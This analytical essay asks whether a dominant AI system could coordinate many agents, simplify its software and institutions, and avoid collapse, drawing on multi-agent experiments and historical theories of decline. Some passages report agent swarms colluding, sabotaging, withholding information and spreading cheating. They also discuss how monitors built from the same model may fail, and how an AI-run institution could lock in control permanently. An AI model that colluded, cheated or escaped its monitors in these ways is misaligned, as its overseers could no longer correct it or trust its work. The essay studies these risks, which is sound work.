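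| Model | Tasks with 10 agents | Tasks with 20 agents | Share of perfect score, 10 agents | Share of perfect score, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 65% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 50% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 41% | 20% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 17% | 18% |

Six of the eight models fell further below the perfect score, and the two weakest rose slightly. The second ten Gemini agents added 132 tasks, 18% fewer than the first ten had completed. The second ten Claude agents added only 72, or 46% fewer. The task itself did not cause these diminishing returns, because perfect play nearly doubled its output. (The paper reports a steeper fall in efficiency, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini, but its figures for 20 agents appear to use a different definition.)

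Newer models still have trouble coordinating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on everyday jobs such as sharing a budget or ordering food for a group. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled more as they grew. Where agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clear priorities helped.

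Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived equals with their own goals. A dominant AI system could avoid much of this trouble by giving its parts narrow jobs and a clear chain of command, but it would then face the delays and distortions of a hierarchy.

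### When communication pays

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that larger teams can do better. In its experiments, agents with no assigned roles shared files while working on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A communicating team solved as many problems as four times as many agents working separately, and this advantage grew with team size. Teams could also reliably solve a problem that no single agent had solved.

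In another test, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents tried to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy. Their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best single agent's program and 2,461 for the best human solution.

Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when computing power is short or when there is no clear measure of progress. This helps explain why their results differ so much from those of Kim and colleagues, who kept budgets fixed. It also favours the argument that cheap cognition would make coordination easier, because a system with plenty of cheap computing power would not face that shortage.

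A team of communicating agents can have a growing advantage over separate agents and still show diminishing returns. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem. Twenty separate agents have an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and 40 have a 98.5% chance. If a communicating team does as well as four times as many separate agents, a team of five has an 88% chance and a team of ten has a 98.5% chance. Communication makes the first five agents far more useful, but the next five still add only about 11 percentage points.

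### How the large projects of 2026 divided their work

Anthropic's early attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem failed because its agents lost track of one another's work. Formalising a proof means rewriting it, here in the programming language Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The company solved the problem by moving the work to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents could check which pieces were ready to work on. Dozens of agents under one researcher then proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days.

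*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me or a researcher. One agent led and 999 helped. They used a database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, and combined their files with Git, a standard tool for merging programmers' changes. They finished in 28.7 hours, wrote a third as many tokens as the first team, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

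The second team finished about nine times sooner than the first, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size. The second team also used a newer model and began with 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas (smaller supporting results) from the first run. It probably used more agent time too. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours put in 28,700 agent-hours, and the first team would have needed about 109 agents to match that in 11 days. Any extra time may have gone to coordination or to waiting for Lean to check proofs.

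Hardware also limited the teams. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs used up the available memory, disk space or processing power, and the company had to stop or restart them. It gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine instead.

The database is a real example of the shared memory that Patel describes, but it did not let every agent know everything. The second team wrote about 2 billion tokens, or 2 million per agent, so an agent that read all of them would have read a thousand times as much as it wrote. Like human colleagues, the agents had to decide what to record and what to look up, although they could search the records much faster.

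In October, engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The agents started from a blueprint with 108 milestones, so they did not have to work out how to divide the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues display the blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

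OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is stronger evidence that agents can divide up a problem, because there was no published solution to follow. About 10,000 agents succeeded in 88 hours, but we can't tell from that how much the last 9,000 contributed. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of work, including 10 hours of steps that must be done one after another. Ten agents would need at least 109 hours, and 1,000 agents would need about 11. Using 10,000 agents would save less than one more hour.

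### Is an economy like a proof?

Several features of proofs make coordination easy. Once agents agree on the exact wording of a theorem, one can use it while another is still proving it, and neither needs to know how the other works. Lean can check each piece separately, so one agent's mistake does not spread to the others' work. Lean also makes gaps visible by requiring a placeholder wherever an agent skips a step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof contains no placeholders. A thousand agents can also use the same theorem at once without using it up.

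Automatic checking also solved a coordination problem that people had not solved. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record of the classification, as well as many small errors. Human mathematicians had built on one another's articles for decades without noticing all of these problems.

Some of the work in an economy has the same features. Software can be tested, accounts must balance, and a planner can compare two delivery routes by distance. Most work is harder to split into independent parts, because different industries compete for the same steel and labour. No program can confirm that a new school curriculum works before children have learned from it. Needs also change while the agents are working, unlike the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has stayed the same for centuries.

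A dominant AI system could make an economy easier to divide into separate tasks by imposing standards everywhere without having to negotiate them. Standard shipping containers made transport easier to divide, because a crane operator can move one without knowing what is inside. But replacing a standard later means changing everything that depends on it.

The 2026 projects therefore give good reason to expect very large teams of agents in research and software. They are weaker evidence about factories, farms and hospitals, because supply chains there are more like the planning game, where every team did worse than a single agent.

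### Could cheating spread between agents?

Larger teams also give bad habits more chances to start and spread. In experiments on swarms of Claude agents, Anthropic found collusion, sabotage and failures of coordination. It warns that quirks that are harmless in single agents might add up to unwanted results for a whole system. Agents in the debate experiments moved towards one another's answers, and they might also copy one another's cheating, though this is an inference.

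A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of starting to cheat without any example, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% in a team of ten, 10% in a team of 100 and almost 100% in a team of 10,000. What happens next depends on how many others see it. If each of them has a 40% chance of copying the cheat, a cheat that two teammates see leads on average to 0.8 more, and the habit tends to die out. If five see it, it leads to two more, and the habit spreads. (Both the 0.1% and the 40% are invented for illustration.)

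This could turn the advantage that Patel expects copies to have into a weakness, because shared records that let a thousand agents learn from one agent's discovery could also let them learn from one agent's cheating. A dominant AI system could limit what its agents see of one another's work, but it would then lose some of the benefit of communication that Park and colleagues measured.

A dominant AI system could also check everything its agents do. In Anthropic's 1,000-agent run, one program examined every command and file edit before it took effect, and another later reviewed all the agents' actions. The amount of monitoring grows with the number of actions, not the number of pairs of agents, so cheap computation would make it affordable even for a very large team. Making the monitor independent of the agents is harder. A monitor built from the same model may miss the same errors they do,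 and if it can see them cheating, it may start to copy them.

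## Could an AI system simplify itself?

A dominant AI system could probably simplify its software and rules much more easily than a government can, because it could measure the resources they use and rewrite them quickly. It would have more trouble replacing anything people depend on every day, since the old version must keep working until the new one takes over.

Simplification matters because it could prevent the kind of collapse in Schunck's model, where the society never dismisses an administrator.

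### Why institutions rarely simplify

Tainter calls deliberate simplification "truly rare" in history. He thinks people turn to it only when they can no longer carry on as before, as in Byzantium.

Institutions are hard to simplify partly because their parts depend on one another. EconLog (2010) quotes the writer Clay Shirky's summary of Tainter, in which a complex society becomes "a huge, interlocking system" that nobody can make a little simpler. For example, a government that abolished its land registry would save the registry's budget. But the tax office uses the registry to assess property, courts use it to settle disputes, and banks use it to approve mortgages, so they would all need a substitute.

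Shirky adds that elites resist simplification because it makes their lives less comfortable. Suppose a rule earns 100 firms 10,000 each and costs ten million citizens 1 each. It does ten times as much harm as good, but every firm has a reason to defend it and hardly any citizen loses enough to complain.

Leaders may not know how much work a rule creates. Tainter observes that information often becomes inaccurate on its way up a hierarchy. A clerk may know that a form takes two hours to fill in, while the minister sees only how many forms arrived.

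Alexander (2012), in *Resilience through simplification*, accepts most of Tainter's theory but argues that complexity can itself become the problem, and that a society can then choose to simplify. Tainter objects that new problems will keep arising and will need resources. That is a good objection to a plan to consume less permanently, which is largely what Alexander wants, but a poor one to removing organisation that does no good. For instance, dropping two layers from the five-layer state frees 24 units a year for the next problem without reducing the state's benefit.

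### Tainter's seven strategies

In his 2006 essay, Tainter lists seven ways to cope with complexity. He does not discuss AI, so the last column of this table, which is about AI, is an inference.

| Strategy | Example | Could a dominant AI system do it better than a government? |
|---|---|---|
| Be aware of how complexity grows | Studying its long-term costs | Yes, by recording why it added each rule |
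| Leave the problem unsolved | Congress cancelling the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 | Probably, but it might neglect people who cannot object |
| Accept the cost and pay it | Higher taxes or prices | It could pay for longer, whether or not it should |
| Find a subsidy | Colonies, fossil fuels | Only if it finds new energy |
| Shift or defer the cost | Rome's debased coins | Easily, with the same trouble later |
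| Connect costs and benefits | Making managers see what their rules cost | Yes |
| Revolutionise the activity | The steam engine | Perhaps |

A dominant system's greatest advantage would be that it could track the staff time and electricity each rule used and the delay it caused, and charge them to whichever part of the system wanted the rule. This would work only if its parts shared information reliably, which the copies of o3 in the simulated company did not do.

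Revolutions are the most powerful strategy and the hardest to plan. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the cheaper coal made it worthwhile to build more engines. Tainter's more recent example is the US military, which has become far more complex since the 1970s but needs fewer weapons and people because it can locate targets precisely. AI research that improves AI could have a similar effect.

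Tainter warns that all seven strategies are temporary, because industrial societies keep generating complexity and have no ideal level at which to stop. If he is right, a dominant AI system would have to keep simplifying for as long as it lasted.

### Does software rot?

Robin Hanson, an economist who once developed software for Lockheed and NASA, argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that complex systems decay as they adapt. He calls this rot and sees it in firms, empires and legal systems as well as software. Programmers can slow it by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. But he thinks they have stopped it only in small, simple systems, in stable surroundings, or with enormous effort.

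Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock* (2025), which summarises an interview with Hanson, distinguishes rot from technical debt, the work that programmers postpone when they cut corners. They can do that work later, but rot builds up even in clean code, because each new feature adds connections that make the next change harder. Eventually it becomes cheaper to start again. Hanson thinks very few systems last 40 or 50 years without a complete replacement.

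He also thinks people who imagine a superintelligent mind ruling forever have not taken rot seriously enough. He acknowledges one clear exception, that some generalist species have kept adapting for eons. He guesses that evolution found no efficient way to prevent rot, and that preventing it has continued to take a lot of resources.

A simple example shows how rot could raise costs without causing collapse. Suppose the first change to a new system costs 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, and a replacement costs 5,000. If the owner replaces the system after every n changes, the average cost per change is

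5,000/n + (n + 1)/2

The average cost per change is lowest, at about 100, when the owner replaces the system after every 100 changes. An owner who never replaced it would pay 1,000 for the thousandth change and still more for later ones. Regular replacement makes rot a steady expense instead of a growing one. If AI cut the cost of a replacement to 50, the owner would replace the system after every 10 changes, and the average would fall to about 10.5.

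In the 1970s, the computer scientists Meir Lehman and László Belady described something like software rot in the first of their laws of software evolution. The laws cover programs that are part of some human activity, such as a payroll system. People must keep adapting such a program or it becomes less satisfactory, and it grows more complex unless somebody works to simplify it. This closely resembles Tainter's account of societies.

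*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites studies of Linux, Apache and Mozilla as confirming these patterns. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) found that open-source projects mostly break another of Lehman's laws, under which programs grow smoothly. Both can be true, since complexity can increase in bursts. The law about complexity also allows an exception when somebody does the work of reducing it, and AI could make that work much cheaper.

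### Would an AI grow old?

In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire offers Linux as a counterexample to Hanson's argument. Linux began as a way to run Unix on one type of PC and now runs on phones and much of the internet. By 2015 its kernel, or core, had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers.

Lemire argues that modular design makes faults in large programs easier to find. If a phone has no sound, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines of the sound driver, so nobody has to search the millions of other lines. Lemire also thinks that the programs with the most changes are usually the most robust, which counts against the idea that changes cause software to age. Lemire concludes that an AI could be immortal for practical purposes, though it would reach diminishing returns if its environment never changed.

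One weakness of the argument from heavily modified programs is that programmers abandon software that becomes hard to change, so the old programs still in use are the ones that stayed easy to change.

One commenter on Lemire's essay described how the software in Nortel's telephone switches aged badly. Almost everything in it depended on everything else, and programmers often copied a colleague's feature and changed the parts they understood. A director compared refactoring the software to changing the wheels on a moving lorry. Another commenter thought Linux had also become less flexible, because changing an interface now affects hundreds of device drivers.

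Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Software Rot?*, where he distinguished a system's architecture from its content. Content is whatever people can change without changing the rest, such as a sound driver. He thinks Linux has lasted because its core architecture still suits its task. When a large system needs a different architecture, its owners usually have to start again.

They partly disagree about what counts as survival. Another reader compared a long-lived AI to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are all eventually replaced. Lemire doesn't regard that as ageing, since the human body also replaces most of its cells. For a dominant AI system, gradual replacement would be good enough if the system kept its aims and continued to work.

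An AI could also restart from a saved version. Hanson has imagined this for software copies of human brains, which he guesses would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and be replaced by fresh scans of young people. But a restored AI would lack whatever its predecessor had learned since the save. It would also inherit the laws, databases and power stations its predecessor had created, and restarting would not make those any simpler.

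### Does AI-written code become harder to maintain?

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months, but code complexity rose by 41% and warnings from automatic code checkers by 30%, and both increases lasted. A further analysis suggested these problems slowed later work.

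That is close to Tainter's pattern, but the projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when AI tools were much weaker. People also still had to read and manage the code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents maintain their own code. The researchers gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each in three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent received a new requirement and its existing code, but had no memory of writing it. The researchers measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than 10 independent paths through them. They calculated each function's complexity as its number of paths times the square root of its length.

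| | AI agents | 473 human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one case, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The average cost per stage more than doubled from the first to the last, although later stages may simply have been harder. These results are also relevant to restarting from a saved version, because the agents began every stage afresh and the code still deteriorated.

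Telling agents to avoid bad habits reduced erosion by 34 to 58% in the three models tested, but did little to slow its growth. Measurement worked much better. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave four newer models an automatic report after each change, listing any function they had just edited that had more than six paths. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the reports removed nearly all erosion. GPT-6 Luna's erosion was 0.70 with a general reminder alone and below 0.01 with the reports. This applies Tainter's strategy of connecting costs and benefits on a small scale, because the agent that adds the complexity finds out immediately.

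Much of the improvement came from splitting long functions into short ones. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18% of the improvement remained in three of the models. Splitting a function can make it easier to read without making the program simpler. But the total number of branches in those models' code also fell by 14 to 21%, so some of the simplification was real. The reports had no detectable effect on whether programs worked. When agents also received reports on test coverage, one analysis could not rule out that the two kinds of report together caused a small loss.

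Untidy code may also matter less to an AI than to a person. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) created a clean and a messy version of each of six codebases, with both versions behaving identically. In one pair, an automatic checker found 94 faults in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one. Over 660 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a now outdated model, succeeded equally often with both. With clean code, it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

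Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the checker, so they had no obvious reason to play down the harm from messy code. But the codebases had at most about 137,000 lines. Chapados and colleagues expect complexity to matter more in programs with millions of lines, and nobody has tested this yet.

### Can agents replace a large codebase?

Hanson said in the interview that complete rewrites often fail because the live system keeps changing while programmers work on its replacement. Writing the replacement faster reduces this problem. If the old system changes by 20% a year, a team that takes three years to replace it has to catch up with changes equal to about 60% of the code, while a team of AI agents that takes a week has to catch up with only about 0.4%.

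Programmers have long considered it a mistake to rewrite software from scratch, but Engineer's Codex (2026) argues in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that AI has changed the economics, and lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes how GitHub used agents to produce 800,000 lines of Rust code, which it could not have afforded before. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, which works out to about 15 cents a line, excluding salaries.

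These projects show that agents can replace large programs, but they are weaker evidence that agents can simplify them. GitHub's project was a translation between programming languages, which can leave an awkward design in place. Wang and Sengupta used a model to turn 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python (*From Translation to Superset*, 2026). They attribute the reduction to Python's conciseness, so the shorter program may have just as many rules and exceptions.

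Tests can also give too much confidence. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) reports that its agents translated both code and tests, and that the translated code passed 98.1% of 1,484 translated tests. If the agents misunderstood what a piece of code was for, they could make the same mistake in its test.

### A payment system that cannot stop

*Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the closest real example. Customers' programs reach Claude through the Messages API, whose traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026. Claude wrote a first version of the new core in about a week. Checking it was harder, because customers rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic used the old version as the standard, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences. *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) concludes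 that generating code is becoming easier than proving it works.

A national payment system would be harder still. Suppose a dominant AI system designs a simpler one in a week. (This case and its figures are hypothetical.) It might then change over in four steps:

1. The new system receives a copy of every payment and calculates the result, but only the old system moves money.
2. Agents investigate every difference. Some are faults in the new system, and others are old faults that banks have learned to rely on.
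3. A few accounts move across, while both systems keep matching records in case the new one fails.
4. The remaining accounts follow, and the old system shuts down after a period in reserve.

If n independent payments show no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So after a day of 100 million payments with no errors, the new system could still average up to about three errors a day. An ordinary day also includes no year-end accounts or bank failures. The AI could test such cases by replaying old records, but only those that had already happened.

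If an AI system replaced an old payment format with a simpler one, the banks that used it would have to change too. Hanson argues in the Overcoming Bias post *Entrenchit Happens* that widely shared practices, from legal systems to the genetic code, plausibly persist because they are too much trouble to change. Even a dominant system would have to update and test every program that used the old format.

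The change-over therefore limits how much cheap rewriting can save. In the earlier example, suppose that writing a replacement accounts for 4,000 of its 5,000 cost and changing over accounts for the other 1,000. If AI makes only the writing 100 times cheaper, a replacement costs 1,040. The owner should then replace the system after about 46 changes, and the average cost per change falls from about 100 to 46. If the change-over also became 100 times cheaper, the average would fall to 10.5.

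Replacing a power grid's controller is harder because engineers cannot fully test a new one by running it alongside the old one. They can see what the new controller would have done, but not how the grid would have responded. They would have to rely on simulations and then switch over one region at a time. Some of the work is also physical. If 10,000 substations needed new equipment and crews could equip 10 a day, the job would take 1,000 working days, or about four years.

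Meanwhile the system must support both versions, so simplifying makes it more vulnerable at first. Suppose the five-layer state uses 30 a year for two years to remove two layers. Its surplus would eventually rise from 35 to 59, but it would be only 5 during those two years, and a shock of 30 that the state could previously have survived would destroy it. If it had started with four layers and a surplus of 52, a change-over that also used 30 a year would have left it with 22.

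## Does having no rivals loosen the brake or tighten it?

Having no rivals would loosen the brake on a dominant AI system's growth and size. Added complexity would still take more and more resources, but the system would save the resources that states use to compete with one another. Collapse would probably be less likely too, since fewer shocks would come from outside. But if the system did fail, the failure would be more complete because nobody else could take over its work.

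### Collapse needs a power vacuum

At the end of his book, Tainter adds to his definition of collapse that it can happen only in a power vacuum. If a failing state has a strong neighbour, the neighbour annexes it, and its people come under a different government of similar complexity. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires ended this way, gradually losing territory to competitors.

States of roughly equal strength also keep one another from simplifying. Any state that simplified would risk being conquered, so each keeps spending even when the returns are poor, as in the European arms races. Tainter thinks this is why Europe has had no collapse since Rome. Such competition also explains how Maya cities that had competed for centuries could collapse within a few decades of one another. They exhausted themselves together, and no outside power was both near enough and strong enough to take over.

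Tainter's claim is partly true by definition. When a neighbour takes over, he calls the result a change of regime or a slow disintegration, so such cases can't count against the claim. Western Rome is also an awkward example, because the eastern empire was a comparable state next door. The eastern empire did conquer Italy, but only decades after the last western emperor fell.

A dominant AI system would have no neighbours. Tainter already expects the next collapse to be global, because complex societies now fill the world and compete as peers. For now, a stronger country or an international lender can rescue a failing state, but nobody could rescue a system that ran everything.

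Suppose ten states each have a 0.5% risk of ending in any year, independently of one another. The chance that all ten end within the same 50 years is about three in ten million. A single system with a tenth of that yearly risk has a 2.5% chance of ending within 50 years. It is much safer than any one of the states, but the people are far more likely to lose all their government at once. (Real states are less independent than this, as the Maya cities show.)

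A single system with no rivals doesn't need to spend resources on deterring them. If two states each produce 100 units and spend 20 on deterring each other, a total of 40, one system governing both might need only 10 for policing, which would free 30. It could also simplify without inviting an attack, which Tainter thinks competing states can't do. Byzantium did simplify while it had enemies, but only because its cheaper army still fought well.

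### Which causes of decline need a rival?

The political scientist Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argues that a state expands until the cost of expanding further equals the benefit. After that, the cost of keeping what it has tends to rise faster than its income. He divides national income into protection, consumption and investment. As a state ages, protection and consumption take growing shares, leaving a smaller share for investment, and the economy weakens.

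For example, a country with an income of 100 might spend 20 on protection, 60 on consumption and 20 on investment. Its economy grows because replacing worn-out equipment takes only 15 of that investment. If protection then rises to 25 and consumption to 65, only 10 remains for investment, which is too little to replace what wears out, and the economy starts to shrink.

Gilpin gives five internal causes of decline and two external ones. The last column of this table is an inference.

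| Cause of decline | Does it need a rival? | Would it affect a dominant AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations run their course and growth slows | No | Yes |
| The best weapons become more expensive | Mostly | Little, since it would only need to police |
| Consumption grows faster than income | No | Only if people or parts of the system could demand more |
| Work shifts to services, where productivity grows slowly | No | Less, if AI also did the services |
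| Wealth makes people complacent and sets private against public interests | No | It depends on the system's members |
| Challengers grow stronger and allies underpay for defence | Yes | No |
| Military and economic techniques spread to competitors | Yes | No, unless part of the system broke away |

Gilpin's modern examples rely heavily on the causes that need a rival. In the seventeenth century the Dutch Republic had to spend more on defence, so it raised land taxes. Food prices and then wages rose, which made Dutch goods less competitive. Britain overtook the Republic, although the Republic did not decline in absolute terms. Gilpin also quotes an estimate that the United States in the 1950s and early 1960s spent 50 to 100 times as much on its military, in real terms, as Britain had in the 1860s, for no more influence. The United States faced the Soviet Union, while Britain had faced no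 comparable challenger.

*Theories of Rise and Fall, Part 1* criticises Gilpin for concentrating on internal diminishing returns. It argues that power tends to produce more power, because each conquest supplies resources for the next, and that resistance from other states keeps this in check. If that is right, a system without rivals would escape one of the main limits on past empires. Gilpin himself accepts that without opposing forces, expansion would end in "a universal political empire".

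But some of the opposing forces are internal. Gilpin cites the historian Mark Elvin's suggestion that an empire's costs tend to grow geometrically with its size, while its resources grow only arithmetically. In an invented example, every province brings in 10, the first costs 4 to hold, and each further province costs 10% more than the last. The tenth costs 9.4 and is worth having, but the eleventh costs 10.4, so the empire stops at ten provinces even if nobody opposes it. If administration became a hundred times cheaper, it would stop at 58. Making cognition a hundred times cheaper would likewise raise this kind of limit by much less than a hundredfold.

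Rivals can also emerge within an empire. Gilpin quotes the economist Trout Rader's condition for a stable empire, which is that no group of regions could do better by leaving. If three provinces receive 10 each but could produce 36 together on their own, they have a reason to secede. China's emperors guarded against this by keeping cities as administrative centres, so that few became commercial centres that might break away. A dominant AI system would need a similar precaution if its parts could develop separate aims.

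None of this shows when a dominant power will decline. In *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, a later collection of essays responding to Gilpin, Ikenberry reports that most contributors argue against a rigid cycle of rise and decline.

### The case that one system could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), make the most detailed case that an AI-run institution could last. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such AI, it could pursue almost any fixed goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible, but not that it is likely.

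Their argument begins with the reasons that past governments fell:

- **Foreign intervention.** A world government would have no foreign enemies.
- **Ageing and death.** An AI need not age, so it would have no succession crises. This may matter less than it seems, since they mention an analysis which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.
- **Rebellion.** Coups succeed when soldiers and officials carry them out or refuse to stop them. Loyal AI systems would do those jobs instead.

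The institution could also keep copies of its software, data and equipment all over the world, so that no local disaster could destroy it.

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant system could afford to have an AI watch every person all the time, though they doubt it would need to. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the annual cost after 30 years would be less than 1% of the world's 2022 output.

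Their most precise argument is about hardware errors. Over millions of years, even very reliable hardware will produce some errors, and one might corrupt the institution's goals. The simplest protection is to run every step on several machines and accept the most common answer. The chance of a wrong answer then falls exponentially with the number of machines, so a reliable computation of w steps takes about w log w operations.

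For example, suppose each extra machine makes an error ten times less likely. To expect only about one error in 10^12 steps, the institution needs 12 machines per step. For a computation a trillion times longer, with 10^24 steps, it needs 24 machines per step, only twice as many. If the resources needed for every part of complexity grew this slowly, diminishing returns would hardly matter.

However, the calculation covers only independent hardware faults. A program can run exactly as written and still draw a bad conclusion from something it has learned. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose that the institution test its AI systems, have other systems supervise them, take majority votes and often reset them to an earlier state. These precautions are sensible, but they add layers of organisation, and votes help less when copies of one model make the same mistakes.

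They say less about the cost of administration. They point out that China already governs close to a fifth of the world's population, and they see no fundamental barrier to governing the whole world. That is reasonable evidence that a world government is possible, but it does not show that it would stay affordable for a million years.

Their main uncertainty about outside attacks is cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one. Storing copies in many places does not protect them if they all have the same flaw.

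### Would a system that stopped growing leave Tainter's curve?

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop all economic growth and technological progress if it had to. It would then face few situations that its original goals did not cover, so those goals would be unlikely to change.

A system with no rivals and no growth would have far fewer of the problems that Tainter says make societies add complexity. It would have no new weapons to match or new provinces to govern. It would still have to stop others from making forbidden discoveries, but this might not get harder over time, because its opponents' technology would not improve either.

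Other problems would remain, because mines run out, pests adapt and equipment wears out. Tainter lists four ways marginal returns can decline. In one, benefits stay constant while costs rise. *How Civilizations Fall* (2005) describes a related danger, in which a society no longer produces enough to maintain the buildings, machines and other capital it already has. If it has also depleted essential resources, its contraction can cause further contraction.

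Suppose a stagnant economy produces 100 units a year and needs 80 of them for maintenance. If poorer ore reduces its output by 1% a year, after about 22 years it can no longer maintain itself. It could scrap whatever it needed least, but a ban on new technology would prevent it from inventing a substitute for the ore. An economy that ran on sunlight and recycled nearly all its metal could last far longer.

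A system that stopped growing would stop moving along Tainter's curve, but changes in its surroundings could still reduce the benefits of the complexity it already had. To stay safe, it would also have to prevent those changes or keep solving the problems they caused.

### Would it stop trying new things?

Success can make experiments more expensive. If a day spent on a long shot returns 50 on average, a struggling firm whose staff earn it 10 a day gives up only 10 to try it, while a firm whose staff earn it 1,000 a day gives up 1,000. The successful firm therefore sticks to what it does well. Each such decision is reasonable, but the firm gradually stops learning about a changing world. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation explains in a similar way why leading companies lose to newcomers.

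This does not require anyone to be selfish or lazy, so it could affect a system made of perfectly loyal copies, though applying it to AI is an inference. But such a system could assign 1% of its copies to experiments and lose only about 1% of its output, if it valued distant benefits enough and did not reassign those copies to more urgent work.

Having no rivals might even help. Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* describes an imaginary planet where an eye has three parts that are useless until an animal has all three. Each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food. Under intense competition, animals with only one or two parts die out, so eyes can evolve only where competition is weak. With no rivals to overtake it, a dominant AI system could likewise pursue projects that would bring no benefit for a century.

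An AI system with no rivals would find it harder to learn that a project, or a whole policy, was a mistake. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels. A fast inner process makes the everyday decisions but may be misguided, and a slow outer one, such as bankruptcy or death, eventually corrects it. Managers can pursue a foolish target for years, but their firm will probably go bankrupt and a better one will take its customers. For a sole power, the only such correction would be its own failure, and no rival would exist to replace it.

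The system could try different policies in different regions and drop those that worked badly. This would catch many errors, but not a mistaken idea of what counts as working badly, since the same system would judge the results.

### Would its parts compete with one another?

As an organisation grows, its members gain less from its success and relatively more from beating their colleagues. If ten partners share profits equally and one earns the firm an extra 100, that partner receives 10. In a firm with 10,000 partners, the same work earns the partner 0.01, but a promotion may be worth just as much. Similarly, losing a distant province hurt the Roman empire, but a general popular enough to save it might seize the emperor's throne.

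Gilpin makes the same point about states, where private and public interests coincide during early growth and later diverge. This can be more dangerous if the effects are delayed. Suppose an organisation can support 1,000 members while everyone works for the common good, but only 600 once many of them divert its resources to themselves. If that behaviour takes years to spread, the organisation may reach 1,000 members first and then have to shrink, perhaps suddenly.

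Unlike the neglect of experiments, internal contests need members whose own success differs from the success of the whole. Giving copies of one AI the same aims may not prevent such contests, since the copies of o3 in the simulated company shared a goal but still withheld information from one another. Contests could arise even between well-meaning departments. If two departments each believed that their own plan was best for everyone, each would have a reason to exaggerate its case to the centre.

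Rivals help to limit such contests among an organisation's members. When a defeat would ruin everyone, members have a stronger reason to cooperate, and an organisation that wastes its resources loses to one that does not. A dominant AI system would have no rivals, so it would have to replace that pressure with monitoring.

### When would the limit arrive, and whom would it harm?

No historical case resembles a dominant AI system closely enough to answer these questions, so the answers are inferences.

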